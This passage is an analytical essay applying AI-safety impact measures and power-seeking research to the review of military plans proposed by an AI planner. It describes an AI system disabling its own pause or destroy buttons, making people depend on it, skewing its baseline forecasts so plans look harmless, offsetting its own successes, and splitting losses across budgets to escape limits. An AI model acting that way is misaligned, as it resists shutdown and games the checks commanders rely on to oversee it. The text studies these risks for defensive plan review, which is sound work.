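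Weights should reflect how likely each order is. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewards an agent for staying able to do later tasks, each weighted by its probability. In war, the commander should also weight orders by importance, because an order to break out of an encirclement may be improbable and still matter more than everything else on the list. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) also describes a worst-case version of its measure, which looks only at the possible goal that does worst. A staff could similarly report the largest single loss next to the average.

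The horizon involves both the date when the commander gives the order and the date by which the troops must have finished. A plan that looks harmless on day 30 can still leave the force helpless on day 5, when half the troops are on the road. Scoring the plan at several dates would reveal such a gap. Heitzig and Potham take a similar precaution in their long-term metric, which adds up power over all future moments and gives extra weight to the low points.

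### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A corps is defending a front, and the baseline is to hold the present line for 30 days. Under plan A, the staff builds a second defensive line behind the first, which occupies the engineers and trucks needed to move troops elsewhere. Under plan B, the planner breaks the corps into several hundred small groups and directs each one continuously. The staff considers four orders that might arrive on day 30.

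| Later order | Baseline | Plan A, run by staff | Plan B, planner on | Plan B, planner off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe a ceasefire | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Withdraw | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Hold the line | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Shift forces to another sector | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| **Option-loss score** | – | **0.025** | **0.025** | **0.175** |
| Average absolute difference | – | 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.175 |

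Plan A improves three of the orders but makes it harder to shift forces. That is its only loss, and dividing the loss of 0.1 by four gives a score of 0.025. With the planner running, plan B also has a single loss of 0.1, because a ceasefire is harder to observe when small groups are scattered among enemy positions. The two plans therefore get the same score.

Switching off the planner multiplies plan B's score by seven. The staff does not know where all the groups are and cannot direct several hundred of them at once. Compared with the baseline, the corps loses 0.3 on the ceasefire, 0.2 on withdrawal and 0.2 on shifting forces. These losses total 0.7, which divided by four gives a score of 0.175.

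The bottom row gives the scores when gains count as well as losses, as they do in AUP. Plan B then scores worse with the planner on (0.225) than with it off (0.175), even though switching it off makes every order less attainable. Since gains in the commander's own abilities are usually welcome, it is better here to count only losses.

That rule also leaves out information. The score gives plan B no credit for making the line much easier to hold, so a commander should see the whole table. The power metric has the opposite problem. If the staff treated the four attainabilities as values of C, the commander's power would be about 0.18 bits under the baseline, 0.52 under plan A and 1.01 under plan B with the planner on. Plan B would look clearly best because its gains elsewhere would outweigh the damage to the ceasefire in the total.

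Another approach is to allow no losses. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) analyses *non-obstruction*, the requirement that switching on an AI system leave people no less able to pursue any goal in a chosen set. A similar rule applied to each order would reject both plans, since each lowers the attainability of one order by 0.1. It would also forbid a commander to give up a little on one order for a large gain on the others. In a losing campaign, it might rule out every plan.

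Small scores can also mislead, because counting only losses makes random errors look like damage. Suppose a plan changes nothing, but the estimated change for each order is wrong by 0.1, upwards as often as downwards. Half the orders then seem to lose 0.1. The other half seem to gain 0.1, but the formula counts gains as zero, so the plan scores about 0.05. This is twice plan A's score, and adding more orders to the list would not remove the error. The difference between the two planner settings is more robust. If every figure for plan B with the planner off were wrong by 0.1 in the same direction, its score would be between 0.1 and 0.275. The same error would put plan A between 0 and 0.05.

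### Switching off the planner

A plan may widen the commander's options only while the planner stays in charge of them. The *planner-off score* is therefore the option-loss score calculated as if the planner were switched off once the plan has run. In the example, average attainability under plan B is 0.7 with the planner on and 0.35 with it off, so half of that attainability depends on keeping the planner.

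This matters most when the commander begins to distrust the planner. On day 30 of plan B, switching the planner off would cut the chance of a successful withdrawal from 0.8 to 0.4, so the commander might be afraid to do it even though the switch would work perfectly.

Heitzig and Potham found a similar problem from the AI system's side. In one of their examples, a person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it, and the system controls whether its own pause and destroy buttons work. It leaves the pause button working only if the chance that the person will press it, at each opportunity, is below about one in eleven. It disables the destroy button unless the chance of destruction is negligible. The system does this without having been given a goal of self-preservation, because its absence counts as a loss of human power, and that loss grows as people depend on it more.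 A planner trained to improve the planner-on score might acquire the same incentive. One trained on the planner-off score could not improve that score by making people depend on it, though its mission reward might still give it a reason to do so.

They suggest making the system assume a small chance, at every step, that it will stop working. They also sketch a harsher version in which it may become corrupt and start reducing human power. For plan review, averaging the two settings into one score would hide the problem. If the staff put the chance of losing the planner at one in five and weighted the attainabilities accordingly, plan B would lose 0.14 on the ceasefire and nothing on the other orders. Its score would be 0.035, barely above plan A's. Switching off the planner is partly the commander's own decision, so the commander needs to see both scores.

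The set-up in *Be Considerate* is closer to a planner-off score. The agent finishes its task before anyone else acts, and the others must then rely on their own abilities. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues list this as a limitation because people and machines usually act at the same time, but it is the right assumption for a planner-off score.

The staff has to decide what "off" includes. If the planner also wrote the supply software and keeps the only current map, switching off only the part that issues orders would be too mild a test. Officers who have not moved a brigade without the planner for two years will also be slower at it. This should lower the planner-off figures, even though *Who's in Charge?* does not treat every loss of skill through technology as disempowerment, which seems reasonable for ordinary life.

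A poor planner-off score is not enough to reject plan B, which gives the corps a much better chance of holding the line. An army would also do badly if somebody switched off its radios, and nobody rejects a plan for relying on radios. But a commander has no reason to suspect radios of pursuing an aim of their own, and armies already prepare for losing them. The commander could prepare for losing the planner by asking for a version of plan B in which the groups reassemble every few days under officers who know where they are. If that version kept most of the gains and halved the planner-off score, it would probably be worth the delay.

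### Whose options count

Different people decide on the four orders in the example. A government decides on a ceasefire, while the corps commander can usually decide to shift forces. With the planner on, plan B makes all the orders that mainly concern the commander easier to carry out, but the government's order harder. A score with equal weights doesn't show this difference. If the ceasefire has a weight of 0.4 and each of the others 0.2, plan A scores 0.02, and plan B scores 0.04 with the planner on or 0.20 with it off. Somebody with political authority should therefore set the weight of a ceasefire.

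A plan can use up an ally's options without anyone in the national headquarters noticing. For instance, a corps that fills an ally's only port with its own supplies improves its own chance of withdrawing but takes that chance away from the ally. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines the same kind of conflict between people an AI system might help. In an illustration by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, an agent that gives enough weight to one neighbour's garden fences it off, so another neighbour has to walk further.

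A staff can score civilians' options in much the same way, by asking whether the people of a town could still leave by road or reach a hospital within an hour. It should also consider successors, who are easier to forget. The next commander inherits the minefields and the empty ammunition depots, and a later government inherits whatever promises the army made to local militias. A 30-day horizon misses nearly all of this, so the list should include a few orders with much later dates, such as reopening the river to shipping within a year.

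A single total for all these groups would let large gains for the commander outweigh losses for a village. Heitzig and Potham's metric guards against this by giving more weight to people who have little power. With their inequality setting at 3, taking away one person's last bit of choice outweighs any gain for seven others who started with one bit each. The weighting also doesn't depend on who the people are. It would give more weight to soldiers in an encircled enemy battalion than to those in the brigade surrounding it, because the encircled soldiers have fewer choices left.

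A campaign usually aims to reduce the enemy's options, so these cannot be averaged with everyone else's. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give each affected agent its own weight, and warn that somebody could set the weights to reduce other people's agency deliberately. They describe this as misuse, but reducing an enemy force's agency is much of an army's job. Scoring each friendly or civilian group separately, and recording enemy options apart from those scores, would avoid the need for negative weights for the enemy.

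Some enemy options are worth preserving. An enemy who cannot surrender or has no route home may fight on. A ceasefire also needs someone on the enemy's side who can order the shooting to stop. If a plan destroys the enemy's headquarters and communications on the first day, scattered enemy units may keep firing after their government has agreed to terms. The estimate for "observe a ceasefire" should include this risk, even though it is the enemy who has lost the ability to stop.

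### Who writes the list and makes the estimates

The planner should not write the list of orders. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence and security publication, reports that plans produced by AI in live planning cycles were orderly enough to hide choices that nobody had yet made. A list of orders written by an AI planner could likewise look complete when it is not. Heitzig and Potham add that whoever chooses the goals can distort the result by splitting one goal into many versions, as in the robustness example, or by defining another very broadly.

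It would be better for the government, the higher headquarters and the staff each to contribute orders before anyone has seen the plan, so that nobody could choose orders to suit it. They could also withhold a few orders from the planner to test whether it had protected only the options it had been told would count. The drawback is that a planner cannot deliberately preserve an option it has not identified.

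Even a careful list may be wrong. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest that designers might learn what others will want by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but do not try this themselves. They warn that a policy based on a wrong list may appear to protect people when it does not.

The people who would estimate the attainabilities have a poor record with probabilities. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and finds them overwhelmingly overconfident. Dartmouth's account of the same research, *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), reports that military and civilian officials shared the bias. The questions included the chance of a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by a certain date, and an option-loss score would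 require similar estimates.

Overconfidence can distort the score in either direction. Suppose the true chance of a withdrawal is 0.6 under the baseline and 0.4 after the plan. Estimators who push these figures towards certainty, to 0.8 and 0.2, raise the estimated loss from 0.2 to 0.6. The officials were also especially prone to false positives, so they might credit the force with withdrawals it could not complete. These errors cancel if the staff overrates the baseline and the plan equally, but it may not, because it knows its present position far better than the one the planner proposes. In the study, two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' judgements, so training estimators before any scoring is an easy precaution.

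Estimators should also judge the staff as it is, including its mistakes. This is easier for the planner-off figures, because they concern what the staff can do by itself. Before approving plan B, for example, the commander could switch off the planner during an exercise and time how long the officers take to find their units and start moving them back.

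## Choosing the baseline in wartime

An exercise like that would improve the estimates of what the staff could do after the plan had run. Each subtraction in the option-loss score uses both these estimates and the baseline, which in the example was to hold the present line for 30 days. A staff could justify several other baselines, and the choice can change which plan looks safer.

### Three baselines from software research

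Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines. The *starting state* is the situation when the agent began work. The *inaction* baseline is the situation that would exist now if the agent had never acted. The *stepwise inaction* baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is the situation that would exist if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing at the latest step.

Suppose a planner has directed a corps for ten days and now orders engineers to destroy a bridge. With the starting state as the baseline, the staff compares the result with the situation ten days ago. With the inaction baseline, the staff has to work out where the corps would be today if the planner had never given an order. With stepwise inaction, the staff starts from the corps' current situation and assumes the bridge is left standing.

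"Doing nothing" can also mean different things. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) notes that an earlier definition assumed that nobody had ever deployed the agent, while later work assumes that the agent is present but idle. The two baselines can differ because an agent's presence may affect what others do. For example, an enemy who knows that a corps relies on an AI planner may behave differently even on days when the planner gives no orders.

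### Interference and offsetting

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent loses points for every change since it began, whoever caused it. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent can lose fewer points by taking the dish off the belt. Blocking a change that others would have made is called *interference*.

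An allied brigade might be due to go home on day 12 of a campaign because its government has ordered it to. Its departure will make the line harder to hold, which counts as a loss compared with day 0. A planner trained on that score would have a reason to give the brigade a task it could not abandon. This baseline also encourages the planner to interfere with the enemy, which armies want, but the planner would gain just as much by obstructing an ally, or civilians whose evacuation is about to fill the roads.

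The inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the brigade goes home whether or not the planner acts. But it can lead to *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes its own success to return to the baseline. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for rescuing things people threw away by mistake. It might rescue a vase, collect the reward and then throw the vase away, because the vase would have been destroyed if the robot had done nothing.

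A planner could do the same with a town. Suppose the town would fall without the planner's help, and the planner is rewarded if friendly troops still hold it on day 5. Defending the town occupies two battalions, so shifting forces to another sector is harder than it would be if the town had fallen. On day 6, after collecting the reward, the planner could improve its score by abandoning the town. This can happen even though the option-loss score counts only losses, because holding the town takes an option away from the commander.

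A planner should sometimes undo the effects of its own actions. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, a forum post by Vika Krakovna (2020), gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and ought to close it on the way out. Similarly, a planner that opens lanes through its own side's minefield for an attack should close them afterwards. The stepwise baseline stops a planner from giving up the town for a better score, but it also removes the incentive to close the lanes, because they are already open in the situation with which the staff compares the planner's next order.

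Vika suggests keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the success lasts. The planner would then earn points for every day the town held. Lindner and colleagues see three problems with this. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the harm it does by staying in the rewarded state. Many tasks, such as a delaying action, have no clear moment of completion. An agent that keeps earning reward after its task is complete also has a reason to avoid being shut down.

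Vika also suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives its reward. A commander could restart it at the end of each approved phase of a campaign, so that giving up the town in the next phase would count as a new loss. But after each restart, whatever the earlier phases used up no longer counts as a loss.

### Effects that arrive late

On day 1, a planner sends the corps's fuel trucks to another sector. The corps's vehicles still have full tanks, so an order to withdraw would have a 0.9 chance of success. By day 5 the tanks are empty and the chance is 0.2. A staff that compares the chance of withdrawal with and without the diversion on day 1 finds no loss. If it uses stepwise inaction on day 5, it compares the planner's next order with giving no order, and the corps has no fuel in either case, so the loss is never attributed to any order.

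The remedy, as with the off switch earlier, is to simulate both situations forward. In these *inaction rollouts*, the agent does nothing further. Turner and colleagues compare the two at a single later step, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead take a weighted average over all later steps:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · V(situation k steps after s, with no further action)

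Here V can stand for the attainability of one order, and γ is a discount factor as before. With γ at 0.9 a day, moving the trucks lowers the attainability of the order to withdraw by a discounted average of 0.46. With γ at 0.5, the average loss is only 0.04, because days after the first few get little weight. A commander would probably understand the loss better from the attainabilities on days 1, 5 and 30 than from this average.

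Rollouts also have a fault, which Lindner and colleagues illustrate with a jumping agent. The simulation lets the agent take off but not prepare to land. Similarly, a brigade withdrawing across a river may have half its troops on each bank after the first night. If the simulation stops all further movement at that point, a sensible withdrawal looks like a disaster. Lindner and colleagues recommend developing other rules for the simulated future, such as letting the agent continue its current policy. In plan review, this would mean trusting the planner to finish what it had started. It would be better to simulate the staff completing the move from the written orders, which is also the assumption behind the planner-off score.

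Even good rollouts do not give a planner a reason to stop what it has started. In another of Vika's examples, a car accelerates towards a red light while a pedestrian is crossing. The agent receives a penalty for accelerating, even if it later brakes, because the rollout ends in a collision. Once the car is moving, a collision is the default outcome, so under the stepwise baseline driving on adds no penalty, while braking might. An armoured column on its way to a ceasefire line presents the same difficulty, as did the mobilisations of July 1914. If the baseline is instead inaction from the start, the column never left in that baseline, so the planner still has a reason to halt it.

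### Doing nothing in a war

It is less clear what doing nothing would mean for a corps than for a household robot, which can usually just stand still. If the planner stops issuing orders while a battery is firing, the guns might stop, keep firing at the same target, or fire wherever their officers choose. An infantry company without new orders will still shoot at people who attack it. Each of these responses gives a different baseline, and none keeps the situation as it was. Troops use up ammunition and grow tired, and the enemy gains time to dig in or bring up reserves. A commander who waits has also made a decision, because the chance to act may be gone a week later.

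Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. The agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the spill changes nothing that matters compared with a crash. A front that will break without constant attention poses much the same problem. If the baseline is a rout, a plan can use up the fuel reserve and strand a division without appearing to lose anything.

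Lindner and colleagues suggest following the road as a better default for the car, but say such a default is hard to define without reference to the particular task. The inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. Directing a battle, like driving, needs continuous control, and they consider designing safe baselines for such tasks an open problem that must be solved before designers can use impact measures there.

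These baselines suit peacetime better for a deeper reason. Lindner and colleagues say that a penalty on impact assumes people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) set the threshold between beneficial and detrimental results at the value that would be attained if nobody deployed the agent. They expect events without the agent to reflect what people want, partly because human activity keeps pushing the world towards states that people prefer. On a battlefield, the enemy pushes towards states the commander does not want. The outcome without the planner may therefore be terrible, and a plan that leaves the corps only slightly better off than if it had been destroyed would count as beneficial.

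Marklund and colleagues measure how catastrophic a result is by how far it falls from that threshold towards the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The scale needs some distance between these two values, but they may be very close if the front is about to collapse anyway.

War is also highly sensitive to small events. Lindner and colleagues warn that in such environments almost any action leads to a very different situation. A heavy penalty then stops the agent from acting at all, while a light one allows real damage. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over outside disturbances, instead of two exact courses of events. The option-loss score already does something similar, because an attainability is a probability averaged over weather, breakdowns and luck.

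### How the baseline changes the ranking

The four-order example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose that today, before the month begins, the corps could observe a ceasefire with a probability of 0.8, withdraw with 0.9, hold the line with 0.7 and shift forces with 0.6. Suppose also that somebody forecasts a collapse of the front, which would leave every order at 0.1. The option-loss scores are then:

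| Course | Against today | Against holding | Against plan A | Against the collapse forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the line for 30 days | 0.225 | 0 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Plan A | 0.175 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan B, planner on | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Plan B, planner off | 0.40 | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0 |

The choice of baseline reverses the ranking of plan A and holding. Both courses fall short of today's figures on all four orders, so with today as the baseline every difference counts, and plan A looks safer because its average attainability is higher (0.575 against 0.525). With holding as the baseline, plan A looks worse because only its loss on shifting forces counts, while holding cannot lose anything compared with itself. Any course used as the baseline gets a perfect score this way, so the staff should not rank it against the others in the column where it is the baseline.

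The collapse forecast creates the same problem as the winding road example. With the planner off, plan B leaves only a 0.4 chance of withdrawing and a 0.2 chance of shifting forces, yet it scores 0 because both chances are above the baseline of 0.1. If the forecast is right, the corps has little to lose by trying plan B. But the score no longer helps the commander choose between courses that would leave the corps in very different positions.

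Some comparisons come out the same whatever the baseline. Plan A leaves all four orders more attainable than plan B with the planner off does. Making an order more attainable never worsens the score, so plan B with the planner off cannot score better than plan A against any baseline. Changing the baseline can reverse the ranking of two courses only if each leaves at least one order more attainable than the other does. The staff can therefore check whether the choice of baseline could matter before arguing about it.

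### Losing options a little at a time

A planner that issues orders one at a time can substantially reduce the commander's options even if no single order does much damage. Suppose the staff rejects any order that lowers the chance of a successful withdrawal by more than 5 per cent of its value just before the order. Ten orders that each lower it by 3 per cent would all pass, but together they would leave 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 per cent, of the original chance. A withdrawal that had a 0.9 chance of success would then have a 0.66 chance.

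The limit fails because the baseline moves after every order. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, deals with a similar problem in a working paper on insuring AI agents action by action. The agent pays for each action according to how much it adds to a running total:

charge = Φ(total so far + this action) − Φ(total so far)

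Φ is a function that converts the running total into a penalty score. When the penalties for each step are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, so ten small steps receive exactly the same total penalty as one large step with the same result. The agent also has a fixed penalty allowance. If an action's penalty would exceed the remaining allowance, the system blocks the action, replaces it with a safer one or asks a human.

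With a budget of 0.1 for the order to withdraw, the planner's first three steps would pass, since they use 0.079 in total. The fourth would bring the total to 0.103, so the commander would have to approve it.

Chen proves that splitting a loss gains nothing only if somebody can observe and add up all the parts. If two headquarters keep separate budgets, or the count restarts every Monday, the planner can spread the loss across headquarters or weeks. In war, the withdrawal would become harder even without the planner, so if the staff measures from the first day, the enemy's actions also count against the planner's budget. The staff could correct for this by subtracting a forecast of what would have happened anyway, but the budget would then be only as reliable as that forecast.

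### The enemy's reply

Turner and colleagues designed the stepwise baseline partly to allow for other agents, such as people, who respond to what the agent does. An enemy also responds, but with the aim of making the plan fail. Turner and colleagues did not test such an opponent, so the example here uses invented figures to illustrate an argument. In it, the enemy can respond to the order to withdraw in two ways.

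| Course | Enemy waits (0.8) | Enemy attacks at once (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the line | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Plan A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Plan A does badly if the enemy attacks at once, because the engineers and trucks are still busy with an unfinished second line. Plan A raises the probability of a withdrawal by 0.1 on the *expected reply*, which is the average over what the enemy might do, but lowers it by 0.1 on the *worst reply*.

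The staff has to use the same rule for the plan and the baseline. If it subtracts plan A's worst figure from the average for holding, it gets a loss of 0.3, two-thirds of which comes from mixing the rules. The enemy's choice may also depend on the plan. If the sight of engineers digging would provoke the attack, the enemy would wait if the corps held but attack under plan A, and the loss would be 0.65 − 0.30, or 0.35. This loss is a real effect of the plan, and a staff that assumed the same enemy behaviour in both cases would miss it.

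When there are several orders, the enemy reply that does the most damage to one may not do the most damage to another. Suppose an immediate attack causes a loss of 0.4 for a withdrawal and none for a ceasefire, while a long bombardment causes a loss of 0.4 for the ceasefire and none for the withdrawal. Taking the worst reply for each order separately gives an average loss of 0.4. But if the enemy has the guns and troops for only one of these replies, the average loss is 0.2. The staff should therefore look for the single reply that causes the highest average loss across all the orders.

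Neither the worst enemy reply nor the expected one is enough by itself. Almost every plan has some reply that would ruin it, so a commander who looked only at the worst case would approve very few plans. Calculating the expected case requires someone to estimate how likely each reply is. A reasonable compromise is to report both, and to limit the worst case to replies for which the enemy appears to have the forces. Both figures will still omit any reply that the staff has not thought of.

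### Letting the planner forecast its own baseline

The planner may be the best forecaster available, but it is the wrong choice to predict what would happen without the plan, because a more pessimistic forecast makes any plan appear to lose less. The forecast doesn't have to predict a collapse to have this effect. If the planner lowered all four figures for holding by 0.2, plan B's planner-off score would fall from 0.175 to 0.025, which is the score plan A gets when the planner forecasts honestly.

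Training that rewards approval can favour gloomy forecasts as easily as false explanations, even if the planner does not intend to deceive anyone. The planner can also make a gloomy forecast true. For example, if its earlier orders ran down the ammunition, holding the line has become less promising, and the next plan will look better by comparison.

Chen requires the parties to write the safe default into the contract in advance, so that nobody can choose a flattering one after seeing the price. The default keeps the purpose of the action but commits to as little as possible. For an agent about to send an email, the default is to save a draft. For a plan to destroy a bridge, it might be to lay the charges and wait. With the default fixed, the staff still has to predict what would happen if it waited.

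Officers who have not seen the plan should forecast the baseline, meaning the options the commander would have without it. They could also keep a record of earlier baseline forecasts and compare them with what happened in sectors where the commander adopted no new plan. The options the commander has today are a useful check on the baseline because they don't depend on a forecast of the coming month, so a pessimistic planner cannot lower them.

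### When there is no safe default

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, May 2026) proves that an AI system's long-run rate of harm will settle at or below a chosen target, but assumes that the default action causes no loss in any situation. In the paper's method, weaker AI models check a stronger one, and the system automatically becomes more cautious after each harmful choice. The proof works because a sufficiently cautious system always picks the default. Overman and Bayati list the assumption of a harmless default among the method's limitations. If the target were 10 per cent but the default did harm 30 per cent of the time, the system would become more and more cautious until it always chose the default, and it would still do harm 30 per cent of the time.

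Overman and Bayati also tried four ways of choosing the default in a programming test with a target harm rate of 10 per cent. One always used the patch that had taken the least effort, and the others relied on the checkers' scores. The harm rates ranged from 9.8 to 11.1 per cent. Overman and Bayati conclude that the method does not need an oracle to specify the default.

That conclusion does not apply to a failing front. In the programming test, the system chose among three patches. Two never contained a planted flaw and the third did about half the time, so a harmless choice was always available, and even a poor rule for picking the default would often have found one. In a second test, with text-based games, the default was the action with the fewest ethical violations. The system counted only violations beyond that minimum, so the least bad action counted as no loss even when every available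 action was bad.

Commanders could adopt the same convention and count only avoidable losses. But they would need to know which losses were avoidable, and they cannot judge that when the planner is better at planning than they are.

### Which baseline to use

*Standing orders*, which tell troops what to do if nothing new arrives, are the closest thing an army has to inaction. Officers wrote them before anyone had seen the plan, so nobody could have written them to make it look good. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the harm an action does against a reference action, and allows that reference to be specified in advance in much this way. But the officers who wrote the standing orders may not have foreseen the present situation. If the orders are to hold until relieved and no relief is coming, following them leads to the forecast collapse.

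*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* also allows a baseline policy as the reference. The military equivalent is the plan already approved. The commander has accepted that plan's losses, so the score shows what a change of plan would add. The danger is that each new plan becomes the baseline for the next. Suppose the commander approves plan B this month. If next month's plan leaves the staff no worse off without the planner than plan B did, its planner-off score will be 0, even though plan B scored 0.175 against holding. A commander who uses this baseline should also keep the original baseline and measure the total loss from it.

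Using *the best plan the staff can make by itself* as the baseline comes closest to the choice a commander usually faces, between the planner's proposal and the staff's own. Vika stresses that a baseline in an impact measure represents what happens by default, not what should happen. A staff-made plan represents what the staff thinks should happen, so the score measures what the commander gives up by choosing the planner's proposal instead. In the comments on Vika's post, one researcher proposes a similar baseline for software, a "dumber" policy that would stand in for doing nothing.

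If plan A is the staff's best, plan B scores 0.05 with the planner on and 0.225 with it off. But writing a serious alternative takes time, and lack of time is one reason for having a planner. A hurried staff may produce a weak plan, which makes the planner's proposal look harmless. Officers who want their own plan to win may also overrate it.

It is probably safest to show several baselines in side-by-side columns: today's position, standing orders and the staff's plan. The headquarters should fix this list before the planner submits anything, or somebody will choose the column that suits them. Plan B with the planner off comes last in every column, so the commander can rely on that result. Plan A and holding swap ranks between columns, so each is better for some of the orders. Here plan A is worse than holding only for shifting forces to another sector, so the commander has to judge how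 likely that order is.

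## What a score can reveal about the planner's aims

An option-loss score measures how much a plan would reduce the commander's later choices, whatever the planner's reasons for proposing it. Some AI safety researchers argue that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect their own ability to act, including from people who could stop them. If these researchers are right, a plan that leaves the commander with unusually few options might be a sign that the planner has an aim nobody gave it.

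Inferring a planner's hidden aims from a score depends on four claims. First, keeping its own options open must help a planner with most of the aims it might have acquired by accident. Second, a trained planner must be competent enough to act on such an aim. Third, keeping its options open must leave the commander with fewer. Fourth, planners without hidden aims must usually propose plans that take fewer options from the commander. Researchers have proved a version of the first claim. The others have weaker support, and the fourth is probably false unless reviewers choose their comparisons carefully.

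### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[ V_R(s) − R(s) ]

V_R(s) is the value of state s for an agent whose goal is the reward function R, and E is an average over many possible goals. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

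Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently off stays in one state, so its power is 0.5, the average reward of a single state. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of about 0.67, the average of the higher of two rewards. With three states to choose from, its power is 0.75.

The main theorems concern which actions are best for most goals. Suppose a planner can end a campaign in one of four conditions: off, or still running and in charge of the artillery, the supplies or the communications. Its goal assigns these conditions rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. "Off" has the highest reward in six of the 24 possible orders, so if only the final condition is rewarded, the planner does best to avoid shutdown under the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, for any set of rewards, at least as many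 ways of assigning them to the states favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one.

The proof requires a finite number of states and an agent that finds the best policy. The larger set of options must also contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that under some relabelling of the states, everything the agent could do with the smaller set would also be possible with the larger. Shutdown meets this condition easily, because it is a single option and almost any other set contains a copy of it. The general result about shutdown also assumes that the agent optimizes only its long-run average reward.

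Two ordinary military plans will rarely meet the copying condition. For example, putting the planner in charge of artillery opens up different possibilities from putting it in charge of supplies, and neither set of possibilities is likely to be a relabelled part of the other.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves that this difficulty is general. No complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. His proof uses a pair of choices like the following. Suppose a war can end in four ways. Under the first plan, the planner can rule out any one ending, and the other three are then equally likely. Under the second, it can give one ending of its choice a probability of 1/2, and the other three have a probability of 1/6 each. A planner that would be satisfied with any ending but one prefers the first plan, because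 its chance of a satisfactory ending is 1 instead of 5/6. A planner that wants one particular ending prefers the second, because its chance of getting that ending is 1/2 instead of 1/3. A reviewer therefore cannot say which plan gives the planner more useful power without knowing what the planner wants, which is what the reviewer was trying to find out.

Tarsney expects the prediction to work better for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would be attractive for almost any goal. It is less informative where many powerful actors compete and seeking power is risky. An army's planner is closer to this second case, because it shares control with staff officers and other headquarters and faces an enemy.

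Even when one position clearly gives an agent more power, going there may delay the agent in reaching its goal. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a power of 0.75 and another to 0.67, but the first is best for only a third of goals. Similarly, a planner with a hidden aim might already have everything it needs, and propose a plan that takes away no more of the commander's options than usual.

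### From optimal policies to trained planners

Real planners do not find the best possible policy, and their designers do not choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both points and caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, partly removes the assumption of a perfect policy by extending the theorems to *retargetable* decision procedures, roughly those that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing their settings. Useful training methods often have this property, because designers want to train the same kind of system for many tasks. The dissertation also shows that the proportion of settings that lead to power-seeking rises with the amount of power at stake.

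Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider how training narrows an agent's possible goals, starting with every goal that fits its behaviour in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, other researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted that training equally well. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

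Training does not determine what rewards a learned goal gives to states the agent never visited, so Krakovna and Kramar can shuffle those rewards as in the earlier theorems. They then imagine an agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. If carrying on lets it reach n states that it can keep returning to, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour carrying on, or 90 per cent when there are nine such states.

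Krakovna and Kramar prove this result under several simplifying assumptions, rather than testing it by experiment. The agent must learn a goal, and training must pick that goal at random from those that fit its training. The agent must give later rewards nearly as much weight as immediate ones, and no reward can be negative. It must also be impossible to get from the new situation back to any state the agent visited in training. The last assumption is a poor fit for a planner trained on thousands of simulated campaigns, because much of a real campaign would resemble them. It may be more realistic for situations the simulations left out, such as a commander trying to switch the planner off halfway through an operation.

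Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that counting how many shuffled versions of an agent's goals favour an action reveals little about what that agent will do. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would give a robber's values. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, most shuffles favour some crime. But this does not make Thorstad any more likely to have become a criminal, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random, just as training does not assign a planner's goals at random.

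Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how someone draws the model. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. If real agents would go, designers can easily make them harmless. If agents would instead recognise that these states are much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what they will do. The robustness ratio had the same weakness when a staff divided one ending into ten camp sites.

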